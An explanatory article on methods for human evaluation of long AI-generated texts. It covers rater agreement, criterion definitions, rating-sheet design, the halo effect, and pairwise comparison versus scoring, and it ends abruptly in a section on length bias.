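# Human evaluation of long texts written by language models: blind rating, rater agreement and the limits of automatic metrics

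## What a rating study of long texts is and what a typical one looks like

In human evaluation of generated text, people read texts written by a computer program and judge how good they are. The program is now usually a language model, which learns from large collections of writing to produce text on request. Researchers use human evaluation to compare models and, increasingly, to check automatic scoring methods. It matters most for open-ended writing such as stories, essays and reports, which has no answer key to mark it against.

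Some shorter tasks do have something close to an answer key. To score a machine translation, a researcher can count the short word sequences it shares with a human translation, called the reference text. BLEU, a metric for translations, and ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, work roughly like this. *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026) recounts that both had effectively become standard by 2010, in a short history of natural language generation (NLG), the field that studies programs that write.

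Measuring overlap with a reference assumes that a good text will resemble it. But two people can each write a good story about a lighthouse keeper and share hardly a phrase. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) warns that language models readily produce valid answers worded differently from the reference, so researchers who keep counting overlap risk rewarding mimicry. Adding references helps less than one might hope. According to *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025), open-ended tasks have too many possible outputs for a handful of references to cover. Even in machine translation, extra references did little to bring the metrics closer to human judgments, according to earlier studies cited in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019).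 Reiter adds a newer difficulty, which is that distance from the human text is no longer a fault if the generated text may be better.

So researchers ask readers.

### Texts, raters and criteria

Suppose three people read two stories and give each one a score from 1 to 5 for coherence (how well the parts of the text fit together) and another for fluency (how grammatical and natural the sentences are, regardless of content). Each person is a rater, and the three together are the panel. The qualities they score, here coherence and fluency, are the criteria.

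| Criterion | Story | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Panel mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | A | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Coherence | B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Fluency | A | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Fluency | B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.3 |

Real studies use the same kind of table with more rows. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored 100 responses on five criteria, so the table has 1,500 cells.

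All three raters scored story A exactly two points above story B on coherence, although no two of them gave either story the same score. Their scores differ because of severity, the tendency to give lower scores than others to the same texts. Rater 3 is one point harsher than rater 1 and two points harsher than rater 2. The fluency scores for each story differ by at most one point, but the raters disagree about which story is more fluent. Rater 1 prefers B, rater 3 prefers A, rater 2 sees no difference, and the panel means are equal.

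Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between texts rather than from raters or chance. The coherence scores are quite reliable, but the fluency scores show no reliability, even though they are close together. Two stories are far too few for a serious estimate. With a full table of scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a family of reliability estimates.

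What raters know about a text can also affect their scores. If rater 2 had heard that a favourite novelist wrote story A, the name might partly explain the 5. Blinding means not telling raters which system or person wrote a text, or anything else that could sway them.

Validity is the separate question of whether the scores measure the quality they are said to measure. All three raters might have given story A its higher coherence scores because its sentences were short and pleasant to read, without noticing that a character who dies in the second chapter reappears in the fifth. The table would contain the same numbers, so no calculation on those coherence scores alone could reveal the mistake.

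### Agreement on the wrong thing

Researchers often treat agreement between raters as proof of quality. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and ratings and interviewed ten researchers who had done such work. They argue that agreement is one useful sign of reliability but should not be treated as evidence of validity, since raters can misread a concept in the same way or make the same mistake when an instruction is ambiguous.

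Fluent writing could cause this with language models in particular. People tend to judge information that is easy to take in as more likely to be true, and Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that raters therefore confuse fluent text with accurate or useful text. In nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, raters had judged factual correctness and completeness on a scale of general impressions. Their position paper does not measure how much the confusion distorts scores, but modern models write fluently almost all the time, so it could affect a whole panel.

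Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, describes two panels of raters that each agreed internally but whose scores were almost unrelated. The data come from SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems produced from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) followed the same instructions and scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. For coherence, the reliability of the panel mean was about .79 for the experts and .83 for the crowdworkers, where 1 means no rater error. But the correlation between the two panels' means was between .006 and .072 across the four criteria, which is close to zero.

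The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on the criterion, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, which is no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article instead. A researcher who had hired only crowdworkers would have had no basis for ranking the systems, even though the scores were highly reliable.

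If both panels had measured coherence well, their means would have moved together, so at most one panel measured it well. Narayanan does not claim to know which, and cannot say what caused the split. Some of the experts' agreement may also come from seeing one another's scores. They rated in two rounds and saw the first-round scores during the second, and their Krippendorff's alpha, which compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, rose from .41 to .71. These results also come from a single collection of news summaries, which are much shorter than stories or reports. Few collections keep the scores of two separate panels for the same texts, so nobody knows how common such splits are.

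### What published studies do and report

The most detailed evidence on how researchers run these studies comes from Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. They started with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences (ACL, EMNLP and their regional sister meetings) between 2023 and 2025. They used a keyword search and then a majority vote of three language models to pick out papers on long-form generation that used human evaluation, which left 1,891. From the 2024 and 2025 papers in this set, they read 356 by hand and found that 284 met both conditions.

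"Long-form" is a broad category here, since the team counted any free-form text except translations and code. Even captions and single turns of dialogue could qualify. Dialogue was the most common task, with 40 papers, and only 13 papers were about story generation. The figures describe how researchers rate open-ended text in general, and a study of whole novellas may look different.

Five coders went through the papers with a list of 37 questions. Twenty of these were about whether the paper reported a particular item that another researcher would need in order to understand or repeat the study.

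The typical study is small. Among papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three. Among those that gave the number of texts, the median was 170 and the range was 10 to 23,040. The form of judgment varies. Raters made binary judgments, such as correct or incorrect, in 26% of papers. Pairwise comparisons, in which the rater picks the better of two texts, and Likert scales, whose steps have verbal labels such as "poor" and "excellent", each appeared in 22%. Plain numeric scales appeared in 21%. Sorting texts into categories (13%) and ranking several texts (3%) were rarer. Some papers used more than one form.

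The next table gives the share of the 284 papers in which Mei and colleagues found each of a selection of items.

| Item | Papers that included it |
|---|---|
| Criteria that the raters judged | 98% |
| Number of texts | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Any information on who the raters were | 71% |
| A reason for the choice of criteria | 52% |
| Guidelines for the raters | 52% |
| A figure for agreement between raters | 46% |
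| Payment | 29% |
| Any procedure to ensure the quality of the ratings | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

Among papers with more than one rater, 51% gave an agreement figure. The last row refers to calculating in advance how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The median paper contained 7 of the 20 items, and only five papers contained more than 13. Not every item applies to every study. For example, an agreement figure is of little use when raters settle each case by discussion. Mei and colleagues would still expect about 15 or 16 items from most studies.

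These gaps limit what a reader can conclude. If a paper reports that its model scored 4.1 for coherence and a rival 3.8, with three raters and no agreement figure, the reader cannot tell from the means whether the raters agreed about the stories and differed only in harshness, like the coherence panel in the small example above, or disagreed in ways that cancelled out, like the fluency panel. Without a standard error or a confidence interval, the reader also cannot judge whether the 0.3-point difference is more than luck. Without the guidelines, nobody can tell what the raters took "coherence" to mean, and any argument about validity has to start from that.

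Reporting seems to have improved. Van der Lee and colleagues surveyed papers from two 2018 conferences. Of the papers with a human evaluation, only 12.5% reported agreement figures, 55% gave the number of participants and 18% described who they were. The medians were four raters and 100 texts. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two surveys cover different venues and set different thresholds for what counts. Their figures on statistical reporting can't be compared because the earlier survey counted significance tests, which it found in 33% of papers, while the later one counted measures of spread and uncertainty.

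The 2026 audit has weaknesses. Its coders gave credit for any mention of an item, however brief, so the share of papers with adequate information must be lower than the share in the table. The audit covers only one family of conferences, and studies in medical or psychological journals may differ. When a paper included several human evaluations, the coders looked only at the first.

The coders also agreed only moderately with one another. Mei and colleagues tested this on five papers. For yes-or-no questions, they report the same result as 81% agreement in one passage and 73% in another. They give Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, as .51 and .54 respectively. Each coder then coded a separate batch, and one of the lead researchers did spot checks. A difference of a few points between two rows of the table therefore means little, but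 it is hard to see how coding errors could explain the gap between 98% and 9%.

### More long-form papers, and a new use for raters

Between 2023 and 2025, the number of papers on long-form generation grew faster than the number that used human evaluation. The yearly counts that Mei and colleagues give add up to 731 long-form papers in 2023, 871 in 2024 and 2,018 in 2025. Of these, 446 (61%), 573 (66%) and 872 (43%) included human evaluation. The counts are approximate because they rest on the language models' vote, and about a fifth of the papers selected that way failed the check by hand.

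Other surveys found a smaller decline or none, partly because they cover a wider range of tasks. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched 24,291 papers for keywords and found that the share with human evaluation had stayed between 34% and 42% every year since 2018, with no significant trend over the last decade. Yang and colleagues, who used language models to extract information from 3,334 papers, found a decline from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Both collections include machine translation, where automatic metrics have long been dominant. The fall among long-form papers is probably real, but the evidence for it comes mostly from one year.

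That year, LLM judges, language models that researchers prompt to score or compare texts in place of human raters, also overtook people in the count by Yang and colleagues, with 46% of papers against 43%. But papers with an LLM judge were somewhat more likely to include human evaluation than papers without one, so LLM judges are not simply replacing people. Researchers often use human raters to check the judge by having both rate the same texts and seeing how far the scores match.

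How often this happens is less clear. Mei and colleagues examined papers from the EMNLP conference and found that people and LLM judges rated the same criteria in 4% of them in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The practice grew over the whole period, as they report, but declined in the last year. A language model labelled the papers, with an accuracy of 76% on this question. Yang and colleagues found that 16% of all 2025 papers explicitly checked a judge against people, or roughly a third of those that used a judge.

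Mei and colleagues saw no obvious sign that researchers document human ratings with extra care when they use them as the standard for testing LLM judges. They recommend first that authors report the core items every time. To show how little room this takes, they described their own coding exercise in a single paragraph, with the number and background of the coders, the training, the agreement figures and where to find the guidelines. They also ask researchers to consider the criteria and scales of earlier studies before inventing new ones, and to explain their choice; only about a quarter of the papers justified their criteria by citing earlier work. Finally, they want human evaluation to be more rigorous and better documented now that researchers use it to test LLM judges. They accept that a team in a hurry may reasonably put speed first, provided that it states what it left out.

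## Turning fluency, coherence and instruction adherence into questions for raters

If a researcher asks people to rate "fluency" from 1 to 5 without defining it, each rater has to decide what it means. Copying the question from an earlier paper helps only if the paper prints it, and many don't. For *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) read 165 papers with human evaluations from the main conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019. They counted 478 evaluations, each of a single quality. The papers used 204 different names for these qualities, but the team found only 71 distinct ones.

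Howcroft and colleagues found that researchers had used "fluency" in 15 different senses, including grammaticality, readability and resemblance to human writing, often several at once. "Coherence" had eight senses, one of which was fluency and grammaticality. Of the 478 evaluations, 279 were reported without a definition of the quality being judged, and 311 without the question put to raters. The nine specialists who read the papers therefore often had to guess what raters had judged. Their agreement on the choice of quality was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between .12 and .25 in their last test. They revised their guidelines afterwards, but the exact figure of 15 is still uncertain.

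Belz, Mille and colleagues (2024) report that researchers still use widely differing names and definitions, and *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) reports the same problem. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) offer the most developed remedy in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*. They added 120 papers from 2022 to 2024 to the older survey and now list 111 standard criteria, each with a definition. To identify what a study measured, they set aside the number of raters, the scale and the task, and ask what the study would count as a better system. The same question is useful for checking one's own rating sheet before raters fill it in.

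### Fluency

A question about fluency has to keep raters' attention on the sentences alone. The instructions in Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, are among the clearest in recent work. Activation steering pushes a model towards a chosen concept by changing its internal activity while it writes, which can damage the prose, so the team needed to measure fluency separately. They asked raters to judge "the quality of the English only" and to ignore truth, usefulness, topic, formatting and completeness. Raters were to mark a text down for broken grammar, senseless sentences, repeated phrases, invented words and abrupt shifts. (Abrupt shifts arguably belong under coherence, which shows how hard it is to keep the two apart.)

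The typical mistake is to lower a text's fluency score because it is off topic. If someone asks for a report on flood defences and gets well-written pages on the history of canals, the fluency score should still be 5. A loose definition of fluency makes other mistakes likely. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, gave raters written definitions of ten criteria and defined fluency partly as the "smooth and logical flow of a text". In interviews with the 20 participants, people said that some of the criteria, including fluency and readability, overlapped and were circular.

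Modern models cause a different difficulty. Xenos and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2, and 77% of their texts got the top score for fluency. A scale on which most texts score full marks can't say much about which is better. Yang and colleagues found that researchers now rate fluency less often in work on dialogue and summaries, probably because models have become so good at it. For long texts it still seems worth asking, with more room at the top of the scale:

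| Score | Fluency |
|---|---|
| 1 | Much of the text is garbled, ungrammatical or endlessly repetitive |
| 2 | The meaning comes through, but errors or awkward wording slow the reader down on most pages |
| 3 | Mostly correct, but stiff or repetitive wording keeps drawing attention to itself |
| 4 | Natural, apart from an occasional awkward sentence |
| 5 | Natural throughout; an editor would change almost nothing |

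These descriptions refer to how often problems occur. The middle point on the scale Xenos and colleagues used is for text that "contains noticeable errors or awkward phrasing". That description works for a paragraph, but almost any text of 2,000 words contains an awkward phrase somewhere.

### Coherence

In a long text, coherence covers two things. Local coherence means that each sentence follows from the last and the reader can tell what "it" or "this" refers to. Coherence across the whole text means that the sections come in a sensible order, the ending follows from what came before, and the text stays consistent with itself. For example, a report might put the cost of a bridge at 40 million on page 2 and build an argument on 60 million on page 12. Each page can read smoothly, so someone who reads them one at a time won't notice the contradiction.

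A single question about coherence lets raters choose which aspect of coherence to judge, and published wording often makes this worse. *Human-Aligned Long-Form Evaluation (HALF-Eval)* (Jain, 2025) scores articles, blogs and essays with checklists. Its coherence item for blogs asks whether sentences are "concise and naturally structured", which is mostly a question about fluency. The item for articles asks at once whether the article addresses its thesis, supports its arguments with evidence, concludes convincingly and stays logically consistent. A rater who finds excellent evidence and a glaring contradiction has no right answer to give. Howcroft and colleagues found fifty questions that combined criteria in this way, with an average of 2.5 criteria per question. Raters who agree on every criterion may still give different scores because they weigh the criteria differently.

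It is safer to ask twice:

| Score | From sentence to sentence | Across the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most sentences seem unconnected | No order is visible, or the reader cannot tell what the text is arguing or telling |
| 2 | The reader often has to guess the connection | There is a main line, but a contradiction or missing step undermines it |
| 3 | Usually clear, with some jumps or unclear references | The main line holds, but a section is out of place, repeats another or conflicts with it on a lesser point |
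| 4 | Clear, with a rare jump | Well ordered, with slight repetition or inconsistencies that affect nothing important |
| 5 | Every sentence follows easily | Each section builds on the others, and the rater found no contradiction |

A checklist probably cannot replace this scale, because the possible contradictions depend on the content of each text and nobody can list them in advance. Counting contradictions does not help much either, since one may be a slip in a date and another may invalidate the conclusion, so somebody has to judge how much each one matters. Raters can write down each contradiction and where they found it, so that the researcher can see whether two low scores have the same cause.

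### Instruction adherence

Instruction adherence is how fully a text does what the request asked for. Researchers sometimes use the same name for a much weaker requirement, that the text be on topic. Xenos and colleagues call one of their ratings instruction-following, but they told raters to judge "only" whether the response was on the topic of the request, and to ignore whether it was correct, complete or useful. That suited their study, but it would be a poor way to rate a commissioned report, which can stay on topic throughout without giving the recommendation the client wanted.

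*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) shows how scores can diverge when the difference stays unclear. The researchers scored about 1,200 short texts from 0 to 2, without knowing where each came from, and compared their scores with those of an LLM judge given the same instructions. Chance-corrected agreement (weighted kappa) was only .46 for instruction following, against .62 for fluency. In 176 cases the researchers gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Many of these cases were similar to one in which a model, asked to "Explain a belief", explained what the word "belief" means. This is on topic, but the researchers thought it a faulty answer to the request.

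Adherence suits a checklist because the request exists before the text does. A researcher can split it into requirements, decide what would satisfy each one, and leave the rater with a series of small questions. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021) recommends making questions as concrete as possible and trying out the whole setup first. For each requirement the rater gives 1 if the text meets it, 0.5 if it does so in part and 0 if it fails. The adherence score is the average:

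adherence = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where s₁ is the score for the first requirement and n is the number of requirements. The half point is there because strict yes-or-no answers frustrate people. In the study by Popp and colleagues, two of the five raters who had to answer yes or no wanted something like "partly true". Five people are not many, but the complaint is easy to believe. The sheet does have to say what earns a half, or raters will use it for anything they are unsure about.

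The plain average gives a missed word count the same weight as a missing recommendation. If that seems wrong, the researcher can weight the requirements differently, preferably before seeing any texts. Some requests, such as one for a bedtime story to calm an anxious child, can hardly be divided into separate requirements. For these, a scale works better: 1 for a text that ignores the request, 2 for one that keeps to the topic but does a different task, 3 for one that does the task but misses something important, 4 for one with minor omissions, and 5 for one that does everything asked.

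A text can score high on instruction adherence and still be badly structured, because a model can meet each requirement in a separate paragraph without connecting the paragraphs.

### A rating sheet for one briefing

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to close its high street to cars on Saturdays and asks for a briefing that meets six requirements. It should be about 2,000 words long, open with a recommendation of at most 100 words, compare three options (closing all day, closing in the morning, no change), give the yearly cost of each, answer the shopkeepers' objections and end with a timetable for the next six months.

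The model might return 2,060 words of excellent writing. The 80-word opening recommends closing all day because this is the cheapest plan. The middle compares all three options on traffic, trade and noise. Three pages in, the cost section gives £90,000 a year for closing all day and £60,000 for mornings only, with no figure for leaving things as they are. The text describes two objections from shopkeepers but answers only one. It ends with a dated six-month timetable, but for the morning closure.

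The rater first gets the text without the request, and answers three questions using the scales above:

| Question | Score | Rater's note |
|---|---|---|
| How grammatical and natural are the sentences? Ignore content, order and formatting. | 5 | |
| How clearly does each sentence follow from the ones before it? | 4 | One abrupt jump in the section on noise |
| How well do the sections fit together? Note any contradiction and where it is. | 2 | Page 1 calls all-day closing the cheapest plan; the cost section shows it is not. The timetable is for the other plan. |

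Then the rater gets the request, with the text still open, and works through the checklist. Anything below the standard for a half point scores 0.

| Requirement | 1 point | Half a point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 words | 1,800 to 2,200 | 1,500 to 2,500 | 1 |
| Opens with a recommendation of at most 100 words | Clear and within the limit | Clear but too long | 1 |
| Compares the three options | All three, on the same points | All three described, but not on the same points | 1 |
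| Gives the yearly cost of each option | Three figures | One or two figures | 0.5 |
| Answers the shopkeepers' objections | At least two stated and answered | At least one stated, but fewer than two answered | 0.5 |
| Ends with a six-month timetable | Dated steps covering the period | Steps without dates, or part of the period | 1 |

The briefing scores 5 out of 6, or .83, for adherence and has a perfect fluency score, but the council could not use it. Only the 2 for coherence across the whole shows this. Averaging the three scale scores would obscure the problem by producing a respectable 3.7.

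There are general reasons to keep the scores separate. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* that ratings of this kind are ordinal. They rank texts, but a step from 2 to 3 need not be as large as a step from 4 to 5. Adding up different criteria also requires weights, which are hard to justify.

The timetable earned a full point even though it belongs to the wrong plan. A stricter researcher could ask for a timetable "for the recommended option", but then the same defect would lower both the adherence and coherence scores. Either choice is defensible if the researcher makes it before the rating starts. The sheet also has no criterion for whether the £90,000 is correct. Adding one would require raters with access to the council's figures.

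### The halo effect

A real rater who notices the contradiction about costs might feel that the whole text is careless and give fluency a 3, although the sentences are no worse than before. Polished prose can also lead a rater to give a weak argument an extra point. This is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the score for every criterion. If a study has five criteria, the five scores may then reflect little more than the rater's overall opinion.

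It is hard to tell from finished data whether raters have confused fluency with coherence, because the two scores may also rise and fall together if models good at one tend to be good at the other. A researcher could test this in a small experiment by shuffling the sections of some texts, leaving every sentence unchanged, and checking whether a separate group of raters gives the shuffled versions lower fluency scores. Criteria with overlapping definitions add to the confusion, so it helps to remove duplicates first. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of Russian-language models, five of the authors reviewed 231 pairs of draft criteria and merged the pairs that at least three of them considered correlated (13.8% of the total), which left 13 criteria.

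Xenos and colleagues split the questions across three screens to keep each judgment from "contaminating the next". On the first, raters saw only the text and scored its fluency. The second added the instruction, and raters scored how related the text was to it. The third gave the target concept, such as dog training or islands, and raters judged how much of it was present. They could not return to an earlier screen, so they could not change a fluency score after learning what the text was supposed to do.

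The separate screens protect the fluency score from what comes later, but a rater who has just read garbled prose carries that impression to the second and third screens, where the only protection is an instruction to ignore the quality of the writing. The study had no comparison group with all questions on one page, so it can't show how much the order helped. The team did learn that raters need explicit instructions. Without a reminder that formatting doesn't count, raters marked down lists and headings as bad writing. They also marked down concepts that seemed out of place, when the question was only whether the concept was there.

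The agreement figures are also little help in judging the design. Twenty-three people rated 296 texts, but 202 had only one rater. On the other 94, raters gave the same fluency score 71% of the time. If two people each gave the top score to 77% of texts at random, they would both give it to about 59% of them.

The researchers capped all these texts at 128 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 100 words, and some broke off in the middle of a sentence. A rater got through 17 or 18 of them in about half an hour. Reading alone would take more than two hours for the same number of 2,000-word briefings. Since reading takes up most of the rating time for long texts, this is an argument for the screens, which allow several ratings from one reading.

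Other parts of the design would have to change. The study had no screen for coherence. It would probably go between the fluency screen and the instruction, as in the briefing example. That order is imperfect, because a timetable at the end may look tacked on to a rater who doesn't yet know that the council asked for one. Hiding the request also achieves less with a long text. After 2,000 words on closing a high street, any attentive reader will have guessed most of what the council wanted. The ban on going back should apply only to scores. Nobody can check six requirements against a long text from memory, so raters need to be able to search it while they fill in the checklist.

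A more thorough solution is to give different criteria to different raters, so that those who score fluency score nothing else. Fluency raters might need only a few extracts, but coherence raters still have to read the whole text, which makes the evaluation more expensive.

### Weighting a checklist by regression

Some researchers want a single number all the same. HALF-Eval is an attempt to learn the weights from data. Jain had raters score each text on the checklist items and also give it an overall score from 1 to 10. A regression then looked for the weights that best reproduce the overall score:

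overall score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + error

Here c₁ is the score for the first item and w₁ is its weight. For a new text, an LLM judge fills in the checklist and the fitted model turns the answers into an overall score, without a human rater.

Nobody has to choose the weights by hand, and the model can be used to see which items go together with overall quality. The best predictor was sufficient length, detail and evidence for articles, and depth rather than generic content for blogs. Writers can use these findings to decide what to improve, which they can't do with only a score of 6 out of 10.

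But the weights can mislead, since the same people gave the item scores and the overall score. For blogs, the regression reproduced the overall scores with an average error of 0.075 points. The checklist may have captured nearly everything that matters in a blog, but raters who formed an overall impression first and then filled in the items to match it (the halo effect) would produce the same result. A weighted sum also lets strong items make up for a flaw that makes the text unusable, as in the council's briefing. A random forest, which can let the effect of one item depend on another, had a lower error on articles than linear regression (0.66 against 0.82).

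The human scores were unreliable. Jain reports intraclass correlation coefficients of −.997 for articles and −.495 for blogs, and calls the agreement extremely poor. A negative value means that the texts' average scores differed less than they would by chance. Jain also replaced missing ratings with 1.0, the lowest possible score, which may have made the scores even less reliable. A regression fitted to such scores produces weights for predicting a quality that the raters did not agree on.

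When the LLM judge filled in the checklist, the regression lost most of its precision. Its average error was 1.43 points for articles and 2.04 for blogs, slightly worse than the 1.28 and 2.01 of the judge's own scores. The regression did better only for essays, with an error of 3.14 against 4.29, which is still large on a ten-point scale.

Jain also reports that HALF-Eval improved the quality of generated articles by 16% and of blogs by 13%. Jain added questions modelled on the checklist to the writing prompt, then scored the new texts with the same framework. The texts may well have improved, but they may only fit the checklist better. New ratings from people who had never seen the checklist would help settle this. Until raters using a method like this agree with each other, the plain average of a short checklist looks like the better choice, and it is much easier to explain.

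## Scoring each text or choosing between two

The rating sheet for the council's briefing asks the rater to score one text at a time. The researcher could instead hand over two briefings and ask which is better. Most studies use one of five formats:

| Format | What the rater does | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | Picks one of a few labelled steps, usually five or seven | A rough grade for each text |
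| 0 to 100 scale | Picks any number in the range | A finer grade for each text |
| Rubric of points | Checks the text against a list, adding points for what it contains and sometimes subtracting them for faults | A total, and a record of where the text gained and lost points |
| Ranking | Puts three or more texts in order | An order, and therefore a winner for every pair in it |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two texts, sometimes with the option of a tie | One win |

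A score depends on the rater's habits as well as on the text. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, note that on a scale from 0 to 100, one person may stay between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. Among the experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), who judged aesthetic quality rather than writing, the average score ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 depending on the rater. One expert gave the highest or lowest possible score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. A harsh rater and a lenient one can easily prefer the same item, and when the experts compared pairs instead, their individual rankings were closer to the group's.

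Coarse scales also force raters to round. Suppose a rater thinks system X's two stories each deserve 3.4, while system Y's deserve 2.6 and 3.6. X is better on average, 3.4 to 3.1. But after rounding, X gets 3 and 3 while Y gets 3 and 4, so Y wins 3.5 to 3.0. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that averaged Likert scores can reverse a preference like this, but only if the systems are less than a point apart. New systems are often only slightly better than old ones. A 0 to 100 scale mostly solves the rounding problem, but raters can still differ in severity.

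Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 crowdworkers read stories by a human writer and by four sizes of GPT-3, a model from 2020. The crowdworkers scored each story from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance that one writer was better than another. The estimates matched all five results the researchers expected, while the scores matched only two. But the expectations may have been wrong. The researchers counted it as a failure that the scores put the largest model above the human, because readers in an earlier study could not tell such texts apart, yet people can prefer one text to another without knowing who wrote either.

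Comparing texts instead of scoring them can improve rater agreement on one quality and reduce it on another. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had crowdworkers judge five summaries of each of 100 news articles, either by ranking them or on a seven-point Likert scale. For coherence, Krippendorff's alpha was .43 with rankings and .22 with scores. For repetition, it was .18 with rankings and .27 with scores. Most summaries repeated nothing and the rankings did not allow ties, so raters probably had to put equally good summaries in an arbitrary order.

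### From choices to a ranking

Counting wins is a poor way to rank systems if some of them faced weaker opponents. Researchers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a positive number for its strength. If system A has strength a and system B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Two equally strong systems each win half the time, and a system twice as strong as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. Suppose raters compare three systems, 30 times per pair:

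| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 20 to 10 |
| B against C | 20 to 10 |
| A against C | 24 to 6 |

A computer program finds the strengths that make these choices most probable. Here they are 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and they fit the choices more closely than is ever the case with real results. Under the model, A should beat B in 4/(4 + 2) of cases, or 20 out of 30, and C in 4/(4 + 1), or 24 out of 30.

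Raters do not have to judge every pair. If nobody had compared A with C, the other two rows would still give strengths of 4, 2 and 1. This works only if the choices fit a single scale of quality. If raters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 20 to 10, the model would give all three systems the same strength, and the ranking would not show these preferences.

The strengths are also relative, so values of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same probabilities. Many researchers report the logarithms of the strengths, centred on zero, which here are 0.69, 0 and −0.69. A system with a score of 0 is average for the group, but the whole group may be bad.

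### What comparisons cost

A set of n texts contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 texts make 45 pairs and 100 texts make 4,950. Raters need to judge only a sample of these. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 sets of pairwise judgments from many fields and concluded that ten comparisons for every item are generally sufficient. For 100 texts, that is at most 1,000 comparisons.

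Even a thousand comparisons of long texts can require 2,000 readings, while a panel of three that scores each of the 100 texts needs 300. Ranking takes fewer readings per comparison, because a rater who reads five texts and puts them in order has compared ten pairs. But few people can keep five long reports in mind at once.

Researchers also need to know whether they have collected enough comparisons. A common check is scale separation reliability:

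SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD² is the variance of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. Kinnear and colleagues recommend a minimum of .8, though many researchers accept .7. They also warn that choosing each new pair based on earlier results can inflate the figure.

Collecting more comparisons cannot show whether the winner is good. The council's briefing could beat a worse one and still be useless. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that a system can also win most of its comparisons but be a bad choice because it occasionally fails badly. They recount that WMT, a yearly machine translation competition, replaced rankings with scores from 0 to 100 in 2017. In a trial the year before, scoring had put the systems in a similar order to the rankings and had also measured their absolute quality.

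### Lawyers using both formats

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers use both rubrics and pairwise comparisons on the same 30 legal tasks. One task was to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favour. The tasks and their rubrics came from a collection built by the legal AI company Harvey.

To test which format was more accurate, the team needed texts whose order of quality they already knew. They told a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities, such as analytical depth, completeness and nuance. They made 50 versions for each task and level. The team chose this method over some that produced more obvious differences so that the comparisons would not be too easy.

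The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one text from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers switched formats after every task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments.

| Measure | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments on each task | .908 | .150 |
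| Share of individual comparisons that matched the intended order | .669 | .542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the second row, the team treated the text with the higher rubric score as the winner and counted a tie as half. Guessing would give .5, so the rubrics did little better than chance.

The correlation of .908 makes the individual lawyers look more accurate than they were. On average, 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels within a task. If each independently picks the intended text with probability .669, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. With three raters, the median number in published studies, the majority will be right only 74% of the time.

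Pooling raters' scores helps rubrics less, because adding raters moves the average toward the order the criteria produce, even if that order is wrong. In the team's comparisons, two texts from different levels earned the same number of points on a single criterion about three quarters of the time.

### How much of the result was length

The text that was meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so a lawyer who always picked the longer text would have scored almost perfectly.

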